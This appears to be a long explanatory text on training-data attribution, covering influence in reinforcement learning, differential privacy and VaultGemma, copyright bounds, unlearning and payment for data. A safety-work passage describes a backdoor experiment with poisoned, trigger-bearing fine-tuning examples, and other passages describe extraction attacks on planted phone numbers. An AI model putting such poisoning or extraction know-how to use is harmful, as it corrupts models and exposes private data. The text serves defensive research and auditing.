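Three features of the training data raised the chance that the language model BERT-base predicted a given answer. The chance rose by 18.5 percentage points when the answer was the one that appeared most often with the subject, by 12.4 points when it was the most common completion of the phrase, and by 3.0 points when the exact sentence was in the training data. For a larger version of BERT, the effects were 19.8, 9.3 and 4.1 points.

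Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are biased if the graph omits a confounder, and the data can't show whether it does. It is also unclear which change to the training data the estimates describe. Developers could make Chicago less dominant in text about Obama by deleting sentences about Chicago or adding sentences about Washington, and the two retrained models might give different answers.

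Comparing models from different developers has similar problems. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives release date as an example of a confounder, because newer models differ in their design and may also have trained on more data relevant to the tests. These comparisons also can't show the effect of leaving out a source, such as Wikipedia, if every available model trained on it.

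### When the model shapes its own data

When a model's choices determine its later training data, as in reinforcement learning, Rege distinguishes *replay*, which keeps that data as recorded, from *intervention*, which lets the changed model collect new data.

Suppose an algorithm must choose between options A, B and C, which pay 7, 2 and 5. It starts with estimates of 10, 9 and 8, always picks the option with the highest estimate, and replaces that estimate with the payout it receives. It tries A in round one and B in round two, then makes its final choice. Now suppose it doesn't learn from round one:

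| | Estimates for A, B and C after round two | Final choice | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 7, 2, 8 | C | 5 |
| Replay | 10, 2, 8 | A | 7 |
| Intervention | 7, 9, 8 | B | 2 |

Under replay, ignoring the first result raises the final payout by 2. Under intervention, it lowers the payout by 3, because the algorithm tries A again in round two and never gets evidence that B is poor.

Rege proves that the gap between the two becomes very small when the learning rate is small and the algorithm keeps a reasonable chance of picking each option. We can also calculate the effect of an intervention from recorded data if the model affects later data only through its choices and we know the probabilities of those choices. If the changed model would have made the recorded choices with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, that record gets twice the weight. This method fails if the model also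 affects its surroundings in unknown ways, for example by changing what users ask next.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate the effect of intervention by adding a term to unrolled differentiation:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + Bₜr₀.

As before, r is the change in the parameters caused by reducing one example's weight. Here r₀ is that change at the start of the current round, when the model collected its data, and Bₜ converts r₀ into the effect of collecting different data.

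They tested this on FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a small grid of ice without falling into a hole. They used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of deleting single pieces of experience, and let each changed model collect its own data over two rounds of training.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| RL-IF, counting changes in later data | 0.687 | 0.041 |
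| TracIn | 0.538 | 0.165 |
| RL-IF, ignoring changes in later data | 0.461 | 0.161 |

Counting the changes gave the best average, but the other two results are so uncertain that the size of the advantage isn't clear.

Counting the changes barely affected the LDS on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. On Ant it was 0.192 with the changes and 0.191 without them, and on HalfCheetah it was 0.218 either way. TracIn's LDS was 0.055 on Ant and 0.138 on HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between environments partly to FrozenLake's much flatter loss and its learning rate, which was 50 times higher. This fits Rege's result that the gap nearly disappears when learning steps are small.

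The number of training rounds over which an effect is calculated can matter more than whether the calculation includes changes in later data. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some experience seemed harmful after one round of training but helped the model over several. Liu and colleagues therefore built a filter that tracks each example's effect over up to five rounds but ignores changes in later data. The filter removes the most harmful examples, and the training is then repeated. Across six environments, training with the filter needed on average 42.8% fewer rounds of collected data to match the performance of standard training.

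## How does differential privacy limit the effect of any one example?

After a model is trained, attribution methods estimate how much an example affected it. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits that effect in advance. Developers choose a training procedure that provably keeps the effect of any one record small, whatever the record contains.

### The definition and the bound

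Let A be a training procedure with some randomness in it, so that A(D) is a random model whose distribution depends on the dataset D. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

for every set of models S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit works in both directions.

Suppose D contains Anna's record and D′ doesn't, and S is the set of models that give her phone number when asked. The definition guarantees that such models are almost as likely without her record as with it. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be, while δ allows a small excess beyond that limit. A procedure that published one random record out of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so the convention is to set δ far below 1/n.

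The guarantee extends to any measurement B between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a model gives to "Warsaw". The average of B is the area under the curve of P(B > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. For each t, the models with B > t form a set S, so the definition applies to each of them:

E[B with the record] = ∫ P(B > t with the record) dt ≤ ∫ [e^ε P(B > t without it) + δ] dt = e^ε E[B without it] + δ.

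If models trained without a record emit a certain string with an average probability of 1%, then models trained with it do so with a probability of at most 2.7% plus δ for ε = 1, and 7.4% plus δ for ε = 2. Applying the same inequality to 1 − B gives another limit, which matters when the probability is already high. Ignoring δ, the two together allow these ranges:

| Average probability without the record | With the record, ε = 1 | With the record, ε = 2 |
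|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37% to 2.7% | 0.14% to 7.4% |
| 50% | 18% to 82% | 7% to 93% |
| 90% | 73% to 96% | 26% to 99% |

A given ε can therefore stop a model from reciting a phone number it would almost never guess without training on it, while still letting one record decide the answer to an uncertain yes-or-no question. One record can change the probability of an answer by at most about 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.76 for ε = 2. The same limits apply to Feldman's memorization score.

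### Clipping and noise

At each training step, DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, *clips* each example's gradient, shortening it to a fixed length C if it is longer. It then adds random noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping threshold C is 1, and the gradients in a batch are 0.5, −0.8 and 6. Clipping turns the 6 into 1, so the sum is 0.7 instead of 5.7. Without the third example, the clipped sum would be −0.3. The example therefore shifts the sum by 1 instead of 6, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 or more largely hides the shift.

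Each training step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and developers add up this privacy loss over the whole run to get ε. Choosing each batch at random helps because any given record is usually absent. Large batches also help because the same amount of noise is smaller relative to the sum of many gradients.

### How the guarantee differs from an attribution score

Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset and record, whereas an attribution score describes one example in the dataset that developers used. In the journey-time model, a bus record has little influence if there are thousands of other bus records, but if it is the only one, the bus estimate depends on it entirely. A private procedure must hide the record even when it is the only one, so it adds more noise than most real records would need.

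The guarantee also applies to the distribution of models that training could produce, whereas single-model attribution is about one run. Suppose a privately trained model emits Anna's phone number. The probability of training such a model with her record is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. We can't tell from this bound whether her record caused this particular model to emit the number. Rerunning training without her record, but with the same batches and noise, could produce a very different output.

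ε is a single number for the whole procedure. It is the same for the encyclopedia entry on Poland as for a recipe for apple cake, so it can't show which of them influenced the model. A large ε also doesn't show that any record had a large effect, because ε is only an upper limit on the effect.

### Groups of records and the protected unit

We can bound the effect of ten records by removing them one at a time. Each removal allows another factor of e^ε, so k records allow a factor of e^(kε). For ten records at ε = 1, this factor is about 22,000, and the δ term grows about 12,800-fold. If a model trained without the ten records produces a string with probability 1%, the bound allows any probability when they are included. A probability of one in a million could rise to 2.2%.

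This weakening is also why a private model can learn anything. Thousands of pages name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, and the guarantee doesn't stop the model from learning the fact they share.

The definition of a record matters as much as ε. If someone wrote 20 messages and each message is a record, then at ε = 1 their messages together can change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million. If all of a person's messages count as one record, the factor is at most 2.7, but the developers must then limit each person's combined contribution to every training step.

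### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the technical report *VaultGemma*. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a batch of about 518,000 sequences.

The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. For a one-sequence document that appears seven times, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million. A blog post also called *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) notes that protecting each user would be better where developers can match data to users.

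They also say informally that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This is reasonable for a long number or an unusual name. But as the table above shows, at ε = 2 a single sequence could still raise the probability of an answer to a yes-or-no question from 50% to 93%.

The privacy reduced the model's abilities considerably. These are its scores on three standard tests, compared with a similar model trained without privacy and a much older one:

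| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and Mesnard's team also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

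The drop in trivia performance suggests that private training makes it harder for models to learn facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science, while Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9% and 50.4%. Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but trained on the same mixture of data, also scored about 50% on both.

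They then trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60. These thresholds come from a small experiment, and VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2 with far larger batches. But we would expect this pattern from the group bound, since a procedure that hides each record can learn only what many records share.

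### Per-record accounting and audits

The stated ε is a worst-case bound, and most records influence the model less than it allows. An example the model already fits well has a small gradient, so the noise hides it better than it hides an example whose gradient reaches the clipping threshold.

*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate ε for each example from its part in the training run. Most examples had stronger guarantees than the worst-case bound, but guarantees were weaker for examples with higher training loss. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the average ε was 44.2% higher for the class the model recognised worst than for the class it recognised best. The people a model serves badly may therefore also have the least privacy. These per-example values come closer to attribution than a single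 bound does, but each is still an upper limit on the example's effect, and it covers every possible query at once.

Privacy audits measure the effects of individual records to find a lower bound on a training procedure's ε. If a record's effect is larger than a given ε allows, the procedure's real ε must be higher. The penguin photograph in the earlier example raised the chance of a correct label from 8% to 98%, so a wrong label was 46 times as likely without it (92% versus 2%). Ignoring δ, the procedure's ε must be at least 3.8, the natural logarithm of 46.

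Auditors create artificial records, include some of them in training, and test whether an attack can tell which ones were included. If the attack flags 30% of the included records and 1% of the others, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, subject to sampling error. A failed attack proves much less, because an attack might have succeeded with a better method or with records that are easier to detect.

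Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested for leaks directly instead of estimating a lower bound on ε. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the model the text before each one and checked whether it produced the rest. The table shows the lowest number of repetitions at which it revealed at least half of them:

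| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

When noise was added, the attacks recovered nothing from any model, even after 50 repetitions. The group bound for 50 records at ε = 5 is a factor of e^250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Either the bound is far too pessimistic for repeated text like this, or the attacks were too weak, and the experiment can't show which. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, and it delayed the leaks in two of the models but did not prevent them.

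### Near access-freeness

A company that worries about its model copying a protected work may not need to hide every trace of that work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore propose a weaker condition. A model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x),

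where safe_C is a model trained without access to C. A model that has never seen a poem will almost never write it by chance. If that chance is one in 10³⁰ and k is 10, the model p writes the poem with a probability of at most about one in 10²⁷.

The condition restricts what one trained model outputs, whereas differential privacy restricts the distribution of models that training can produce. A model could therefore satisfy the condition even if its weights contained the entire training set. The condition is also one-sided, since p may be much less likely than the safe model to produce a given output. Vyas and colleagues argue that this suits copyright, because leaking a few bits about a person, such as a diagnosis, can violate their privacy, but a few bits of a poem are too little to infringe its copyright.

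They can build such a model without adding noise. They split the data into halves so that each protected work appears in only one, train a model on each half, and give every output the lower of its two probabilities. They then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one half contains poem A and the other contains poem B:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | Rescaled |
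|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model keeps only what could be learned from each half separately. It would still name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, because both halves contain pages about the city. It would also still recite a poem if each half contained a copy.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this construction can fail badly. A training procedure might store every work and return it when a prompt describes its ideas. If Model 1 was trained on poem A, it returns poem A with certainty when asked for a poem on that theme. Model 2 was not trained on poem A and gives it a probability of perhaps one in a billion. The lower of the two probabilities is one in a billion for poem A and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model returns poem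 A every time. The condition still holds, but only with a k of about 30 for that prompt, which makes the bound useless. Even when k is small for every prompt, a user can recover the training data a little at a time by asking many questions.

Both of Cohen's examples use training procedures designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

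### Do such bounds capture copying?

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) that limits on an example's influence are both too strict and too lenient as a test for copyright infringement.

Differential privacy and near access-freeness are too strict as tests for copyright infringement because copyright law lets authors draw heavily on earlier works. Ideas, facts and works whose copyright has expired are free to use, and even copying protected expression can be fair use, as in a parody. A model that had never seen a song couldn't parody it, so a model required to behave much like that one couldn't write a lawful parody either. Near access-freeness can even rule out a model that always produces the same wholly original picture, if the safe models are unlikely to produce it.

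They are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on Warhol's portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright without being trained on the photograph itself, so removing the photograph from the training data would show no effect. The same problem arises when a newspaper's stories appear on other sites.

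Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen cites, make the more basic legal objection that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but wants conditions that are enough to prevent accidental copying, even if they also forbid some lawful uses. Suppose a user would have at most a probability β of producing something substantially similar to a given work if the model had been trained without that work or anything derived from it. Cohen proves that if training is differentially private, and no work's protected expression appears in more than one record, this user's overall risk of copying with the real model is at most about e^ε · N · β, where N is the number of protected works in the data and δ is negligible. With ε = 5 and 20,000 works, keeping this bound below 1%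 requires β to be below about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that careful users can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but can't prove it.

The requirement about single records is the hardest to meet. Cohen considers it hopeless for the data needed to pretrain a large model, but more realistic for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. Private training can therefore make accidental copying unlikely when the data is clean enough, but exceeding the bound doesn't prove that an output is infringing.

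### Crediting the records that matter

Many licences allow people to reuse a work if they credit its author. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) adapt differential privacy to this case in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*. Their procedure outputs a model and a list of credited records. Credited records may influence the model without limit, but for any other record, the output must be (ε, δ)-close to what the procedure would have produced without it. This condition is equivalent to differential privacy when the list is always empty, and imposes no constraint when the list always contains every record.

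Suppose a procedure sees the numbers 1, 2 and 3 labelled "low" and 10 and 12 labelled "high", and puts the boundary at 6.5, halfway between the highest "low" number and the lowest "high" one. Deleting the 1, the 2 or the 12 doesn't move the boundary, so only the 3 and the 10 need credit. Livni and colleagues give the general version, a support vector machine, which satisfies the condition with ε = δ = 0.

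The condition also treats redundant data differently from leave-one-out. If the data contains two copies of the 10, deleting either one leaves the boundary at 6.5, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero. But the procedure must credit at least one of them. If it credited neither, deleting one copy would have to leave the whole output unchanged, including the list of credited examples, so the remaining 10 would still be uncredited. Deleting that one would then have to leave the boundary unchanged too, but the boundary moves. The condition doesn't require the procedure to divide credit fairly between the copies' owners.

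Livni and colleagues prove that a procedure can learn anything learnable in a standard theoretical setting while crediting only a few records. The number of credited records grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the choice of which records to credit must itself be private, most of this advantage disappears.

Credit for a whole model is of limited use to an artist who wants credit for a particular picture. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) therefore studies credit for individual outputs. It covers only documents that a language model can consult while answering, not the model's training data. Cohen and Zhang found that crediting sources correctly for each token doesn't guarantee correct credit for the whole text.

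In their counterexample, a model writes two tokens and can consult one document. The first token is "a" with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise "b", with or without the document. The second token depends on the first:

| First token | Second token with the document | Second token without it |
|---|---|---|
| a | "a" with credit, or "b" without credit, equally often | Always "b" |
| b | Always "a", with credit | Always "a" |

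Each step meets the condition exactly, because whenever the model doesn't credit the document, it writes what it would have written without it. But the only complete text the model ever writes without crediting the document is "ab". Without the document, it would write "ab" only 1% of the time and "ba" the other 99%.

Cohen and Zhang also considered adding credit to an existing model without changing the text it generates. They proved that a method that can only query the model, and must avoid giving much more credit than necessary, can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the output.

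## Which counterfactual do debugging, safety work, deletion and payment each need?

Errors in attribution scores matter more for some decisions than for others. A developer searching for mislabelled photographs will look at each photograph before changing its label, so a bad score wastes only a few seconds. A developer who has promised to remove someone's records from a model can't confirm the removal by looking at the model. For payment, the parties have to agree on what the money rewards before anyone calculates a score.

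### Debugging

Suppose a developer has 45,000 labelled photographs, about 9,000 of them with wrong labels, and has time to check only 4,500. This is the situation that Li and colleagues created when they ranked photographs by their estimated harm to a smaller set with verified labels. Their results imply that the developer would find roughly this many wrong labels:

| How the developer chooses 4,500 photographs | Wrong labels found |
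|---|---|
| At random | 890 |
| Representation similarity | 990 |
| Influence functions (LiSSA), measuring the margin | 3,510 |
| TracIn, measuring the logit | 3,740 |

The developer can check each label, so the scores only have to put the bad labels near the top. As Bae and colleagues argued, a local answer is good enough for that.

Deleting the top-ranked photographs without looking at them requires more evidence. The developer should retrain without them and compare the new model with one trained without the same number of random photographs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the rankings from TracIn and influence functions passed this test, but accuracy fell when they deleted the photographs ranked highest by representation similarity, as it did when they deleted random ones.

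Scores from the finished model can also miss the labelling mistakes that the model has learned most thoroughly. Suppose a photograph of a car is labelled "truck", and the model now gives "truck" a probability of 0.999. Because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the label's probability approaches 1, this photograph's gradient is about a five-hundredth the size of the gradient for a blurry but correctly labelled photograph whose label has a probability of 0.5. Deng and colleagues cite Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument that influence functions rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential for this reason. A method that uses checkpoints from early in training, when the model still gave the wrong label a low probability, is more likely to catch the mistake.

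Deng and colleagues also cite evidence that influence functions are sensitive to model size, training settings and the damping constant. A developer can test sensitivity to the damping constant without retraining by recomputing the ranking with a few different values. If the top of the list changes completely, the list is a poor guide to what needs checking.

A wrong answer from a language model is harder to debug than a wrong label. Worledge and colleagues point out that influence methods can pick out training documents whose content has nothing to do with the answer. Suppose a model names Kraków as the capital of Poland, and the most influential documents are a table of city populations and an old atlas that makes the same mistake. Both may have affected the answer, but only the atlas contains an error to correct. The developer therefore needs documents that both influenced the answer and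 support it. A search for support alone would also return pages that the model never trained on, and correcting those would not change the model's answer.

### Safety work

When a model behaves dangerously, its developers may want to know which data to leave out of the next training run. They need to predict how often a model trained without certain examples would do the dangerous thing over a range of prompts. They usually need to consider removing a whole group of examples, because a model rarely learns a behaviour from just one.

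In Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the attack still worked more than half the time after they removed about 250 of the 500 poisoned examples, but hardly ever after they removed about 375. If the backdoor appears only above some number of poisoned examples, deleting any single one from the full set has almost no effect, and a developer who tested them one at a time would conclude that all 500 were harmless.

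Searching for training examples that resemble the bad output can also mislead developers. In the same experiment, representation similarity put about 21% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger phrase among its top 500, twice the share expected from a random ranking. When TracIn measured the logit of the wrong answer, it put only 0.1% of them in its top 500. The model learns from the harmless examples when not to misbehave, so deleting them could make the problem worse.

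Researchers confirmed several such findings by retraining in 2025 and 2026, but mostly on fine-tuning data. Besides the backdoor result, Kowal and colleagues made models much less malicious by removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest, and Jiao and colleagues got noisier reductions in harmful replies. These experiments used thousands of examples, so the researchers could retrain many times. Pretraining data is far harder to study because scoring every document with gradients takes about as much computation as another pass of training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* also reports that one example's effect spreads thinly over a huge number of parameters and is hard to separate from noise. Its method therefore uses gradients of the model's internal representations instead of gradients of all the parameters.

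Developers have good reasons to use attribution tools privately and few to offer them to the public. Letting outsiders trace a reply to its training data would reveal what the developers collected, which could help competitors and lead to lawsuits. Developers could limit what they reveal by naming only the source and withholding the text. It is also unclear how much attribution would reduce the overall risks from advanced AI, because a method that finds the data behind a harmful behavior can also find the data that makes a model more capable.

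Testing a safety finding takes more than a few sample conversations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to 1% of prompts, and developers hope to halve this by removing a group of training examples. They would need about 5,400 replies from each model to reduce the standard error of the difference to a third of the expected fall. They would also need several training seeds, since the rate may vary between runs, and a comparison model trained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen data. The prompts should differ from those used to find the examples, or the test may show only that the model has stopped responding badly to those prompts.

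### Deletion

If a person withdraws consent for a company to use their data, or a licence expires, the company may have to remove the data's effect from a model. To do so, it needs to produce the model it could have had without the data. Researchers call this *machine unlearning*.

Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset, z the record to delete and U the procedure that changes the trained model. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every set S of possible models,

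P(U(A(D), D, z) is in S) = P(A(D without z) is in S).

The two sides are probability distributions, because training involves random choices. Unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without z, but the result doesn't have to match any particular retrained model. Discarding the model and retraining without z satisfies the definition. If the model is just the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, a much quicker method also satisfies it. Developers who keep the total (16) and the count (4) can delete the 10 by computing (16 − 10)/(4 − 1) = 2.

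Neural networks have no such running total, but developers can prepare for deletion by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each. With a million records in ten parts, deleting one record means retraining one model on about 100,000 records. This advantage shrinks quickly as requests arrive, since ten random deletions affect six or seven parts on average and a hundred affect nearly all of them. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data. Dai and Gifford's ensembles for attribution work on a similar principle.

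#### Approximate and certified unlearning

*Approximate unlearning* changes the existing model to bring it close to a retrained one. Developers can do this by applying the parameter change that the influence function estimates, or by taking a Newton step. When they delete the 10 from the four numbers, the influence function gives a mean of 2.5 and the Newton step gives the retrained value of 2.

*Certified unlearning* adds a guarantee about the remaining difference. Chuan Guo and colleagues defined it in 2020 by requiring that, for every set S,

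e^(−ε) P(A(D without z) is in S) ≤ P(U(A(D), D, z) is in S) ≤ e^ε P(A(D without z) is in S).

Exact unlearning is the case where ε = 0. To meet the condition with a larger ε, developers add random noise that hides the gap between the corrected model and a retrained one. Suppose they add noise to both models from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e with each unit of distance from its centre. If the models were a distance g apart before the noise was added, the probabilities of any result differ by a factor of at most e^g.

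| What the developers do before adding noise | Value | Distance from the retrained value | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Apply the influence estimate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| Take a Newton step | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row shows the differential privacy approach, which hides every record in advance and so needs no deletion step. Developers would need to spread the noise four times as widely to reach a factor of 1.65 without correcting the model. Certified unlearning needs less noise because it hides only the error of the correction, but developers have to process each deletion request, and the errors can add up over many requests.

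Deletion tools also need an upper limit on the error between the corrected model and a retrained one. They must be able to compute it without retraining, since retraining would make the correction pointless. Guo and colleagues derived such a limit for regularised linear models, where the loss has a single minimum and a known minimum curvature. The loss of a large neural network has neither property. The influence correction can also fail completely in such a network, as it would for the coffee receipt in the café model. The receipt's influence estimate is zero, but retraining without it changes the model's price for a coffee. Deletion tools can't tolerate this gap between a small adjustment and retraining, though debugging tools can.

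Murata and colleagues used unlearning as a substitute for retraining, and it usually identified the class of images that had most influenced a picture. That is useful for picking a leading source, but it is far from enough to support a promise to delete that source.

#### Suppressing an output

Developers can also train a model to stop producing certain text, or filter its replies. Suppose a model learned Anna's phone number from her record. After extra training, it refuses when a user asks for the number, but still fills it in when given a letter that begins with her address and ends with "phone:". A model retrained without her record would not produce the number in either case. The extra training did not remove what the model had learned.

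Exact unlearning can also succeed without keeping a fact private. If a sports club's website also lists the number, a model retrained without Anna's record may still give it to anyone who asks, even though the record no longer has any effect. Someone who wants a fact to stay private needs either suppression or the removal of every copy, whereas someone who is withdrawing a particular document needs unlearning.

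Suppression has already played a part in a court case, Kadrey v. Meta, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta had trained its models further so that they would not output certain text from their training data. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract the books and could not get more than 50 tokens from any of them. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the model most prone to repeating text. These tests measured what the models would output, so they could not show what the models would have been like without the books. The court noted that the plaintiffs had not asked for an injunction that would make Meta retrain.

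To test unlearning, developers can train several small models without the deleted data and check whether the unlearned model falls within their range. Suppose the retrained models have a loss of between 3.0 and 3.4 on Anna's record, and the original model had a loss of 0.5. An unlearned model with a loss of 1.5 still retains some information about the record. One with a loss of 9 has also failed, because a model trained without the record wouldn't have a loss that high, and an outsider could infer that Anna had asked for a deletion. Developers can also fine-tune both kinds of model on a little related text. If the unlearned model recovers the number in Anna's record much faster than the retrained ones, it still contained the information.

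### Payment

Payment for training data needs a different measurement depending on whether it is meant to reward the owner for data that improved the model, compensate the owner for lost sales, or pay for a particular output that draws on a work.

Suppose payment rewards improvement, and a model's test score rises by one point whenever its developers double the number of books in the training data. If a corpus of one book or none gives a score of zero, a model trained on a million equally useful books scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 points. Ten publishers each own 100,000 of these books.

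| Unit | Fall in the score if removed | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| One book | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 |
| One publisher's books | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| All the books | 19.9 | 19.9 |

Removing a single book has an effect close to zero because 999,999 others remain, and gaining a whole point requires doubling the corpus. The book's Shapley share is about 14 times larger because it includes cases where the book joins a small collection, but it is still tiny. The ten publishers' separate removal effects add up to only 1.5 points, so paying each publisher for its own effect would distribute about 8% of the books' combined value.

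Nobody could check the first figure by experiment. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across training seeds, measuring one book's effect to within a third of its size would take about 86 billion training runs with the book and as many without it. Measuring the effect of one publisher's list with the same relative precision would take about eight runs with the list and eight without it.

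#### The evidence in Kadrey v. Meta

In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta relied on the effect of a single book, arguing that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". Meta concluded that the authors' books had no determinable value as training data, and that no market for licensing them could therefore form. It added that because authors usually keep the relevant rights, a developer would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of separate negotiations.

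The premise is plausible and matches the first row of the table, but books in general can still be valuable to a developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that books make especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and well written. One Meta employee had called them the "best resources we can think of", and the company's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The premise and the court's finding can both be true, just as a model can do without any one page about Warsaw but not without all of them.

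The point about negotiations is stronger. If a developer divided $100 million equally among a million books, each book's share would be $100, which could easily be less than the cost of agreeing a contract. Pooling the rights would reduce that cost, and a pool is also large enough to have a measurable effect. But the court noted that publishers generally don't hold the rights to license books for AI training, and that no organisation licenses them collectively. So a publisher's catalogue may be a sensible group for an experiment even if nobody can license it as a whole.

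American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and the most important factor is usually the effect on the market for the original work. The court explained that this effect should be judged by comparing a language model trained on copyrighted books with one trained without them, not with a world that has no language models. The counterfactual therefore removes every copyrighted book, not just the thirteen authors' books. The remaining data would still include books whose copyright has expired, so the model might be able to write passable novels.

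Even a perfect estimate of that difference would not have settled the case. To infer lost sales, the court needed to find that people would use Llama to write competing books, that readers would buy those books instead of the authors' own, and that Llama wrote them better because it had trained on copyrighted work. Attribution can help only with the last of these. The authors offered no real evidence on any of the three, and the court ruled for Meta on the claim about training. It also held that lost fees for licensing the books as training data don't count as harm, whether or not a market for such licences exists. The judge stressed that better evidence of competition from AI-written books could lead to the opposite result in other cases.

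The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that publishers as well as authors are plaintiffs in a newer suit against Meta. This makes a publisher's whole catalogue a more natural unit of evidence than it was in Kadrey. The complaint also emphasises how Meta obtained the books, which cannot be determined by measuring their contribution.

#### Paying for particular outputs

Deleting one novel from trillions of words of training data would hardly change a model's performance on a science test, but deleting every copy could greatly reduce its ability to recite the novel. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* describes research on how much of that book the model could reproduce. An author who wants payment for copying therefore needs a measure of what the model can reproduce, and the counterfactual must also remove copies and long quotations on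 other sites.

A similar question arises when a generated picture resembles an artist's work. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, cite copyright owners' concerns as one reason to estimate how each group of training images affects a generated picture. Like Murata and colleagues, they measure a stand-in for the picture's probability, such as the loss on it. Their method did better than earlier ones on the LDS and in a test that retrains the model without the images ranked highest.

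An attribution score can do well in tests without having a clear meaning. An earlier method for diffusion models worked best when its designers replaced the training loss with a theoretically incorrect one. The correct loss compares the noise the model predicts with the noise actually added to a picture, but the replacement measures only the size of the prediction. A researcher may accept the method because it predicts retraining well, but an artist whose income depended on it could reasonably ask what the score represents and whether the method would still work for pictures unlike those in the test.

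Contracts can also set prices without measuring contribution. Meta's lawyers noted that developers sometimes pay for convenient or well-organised access to text that nobody owns, such as court opinions. The price then reflects the cost of collecting the text some other way, so the relevant question is roughly what the developers would have used instead.

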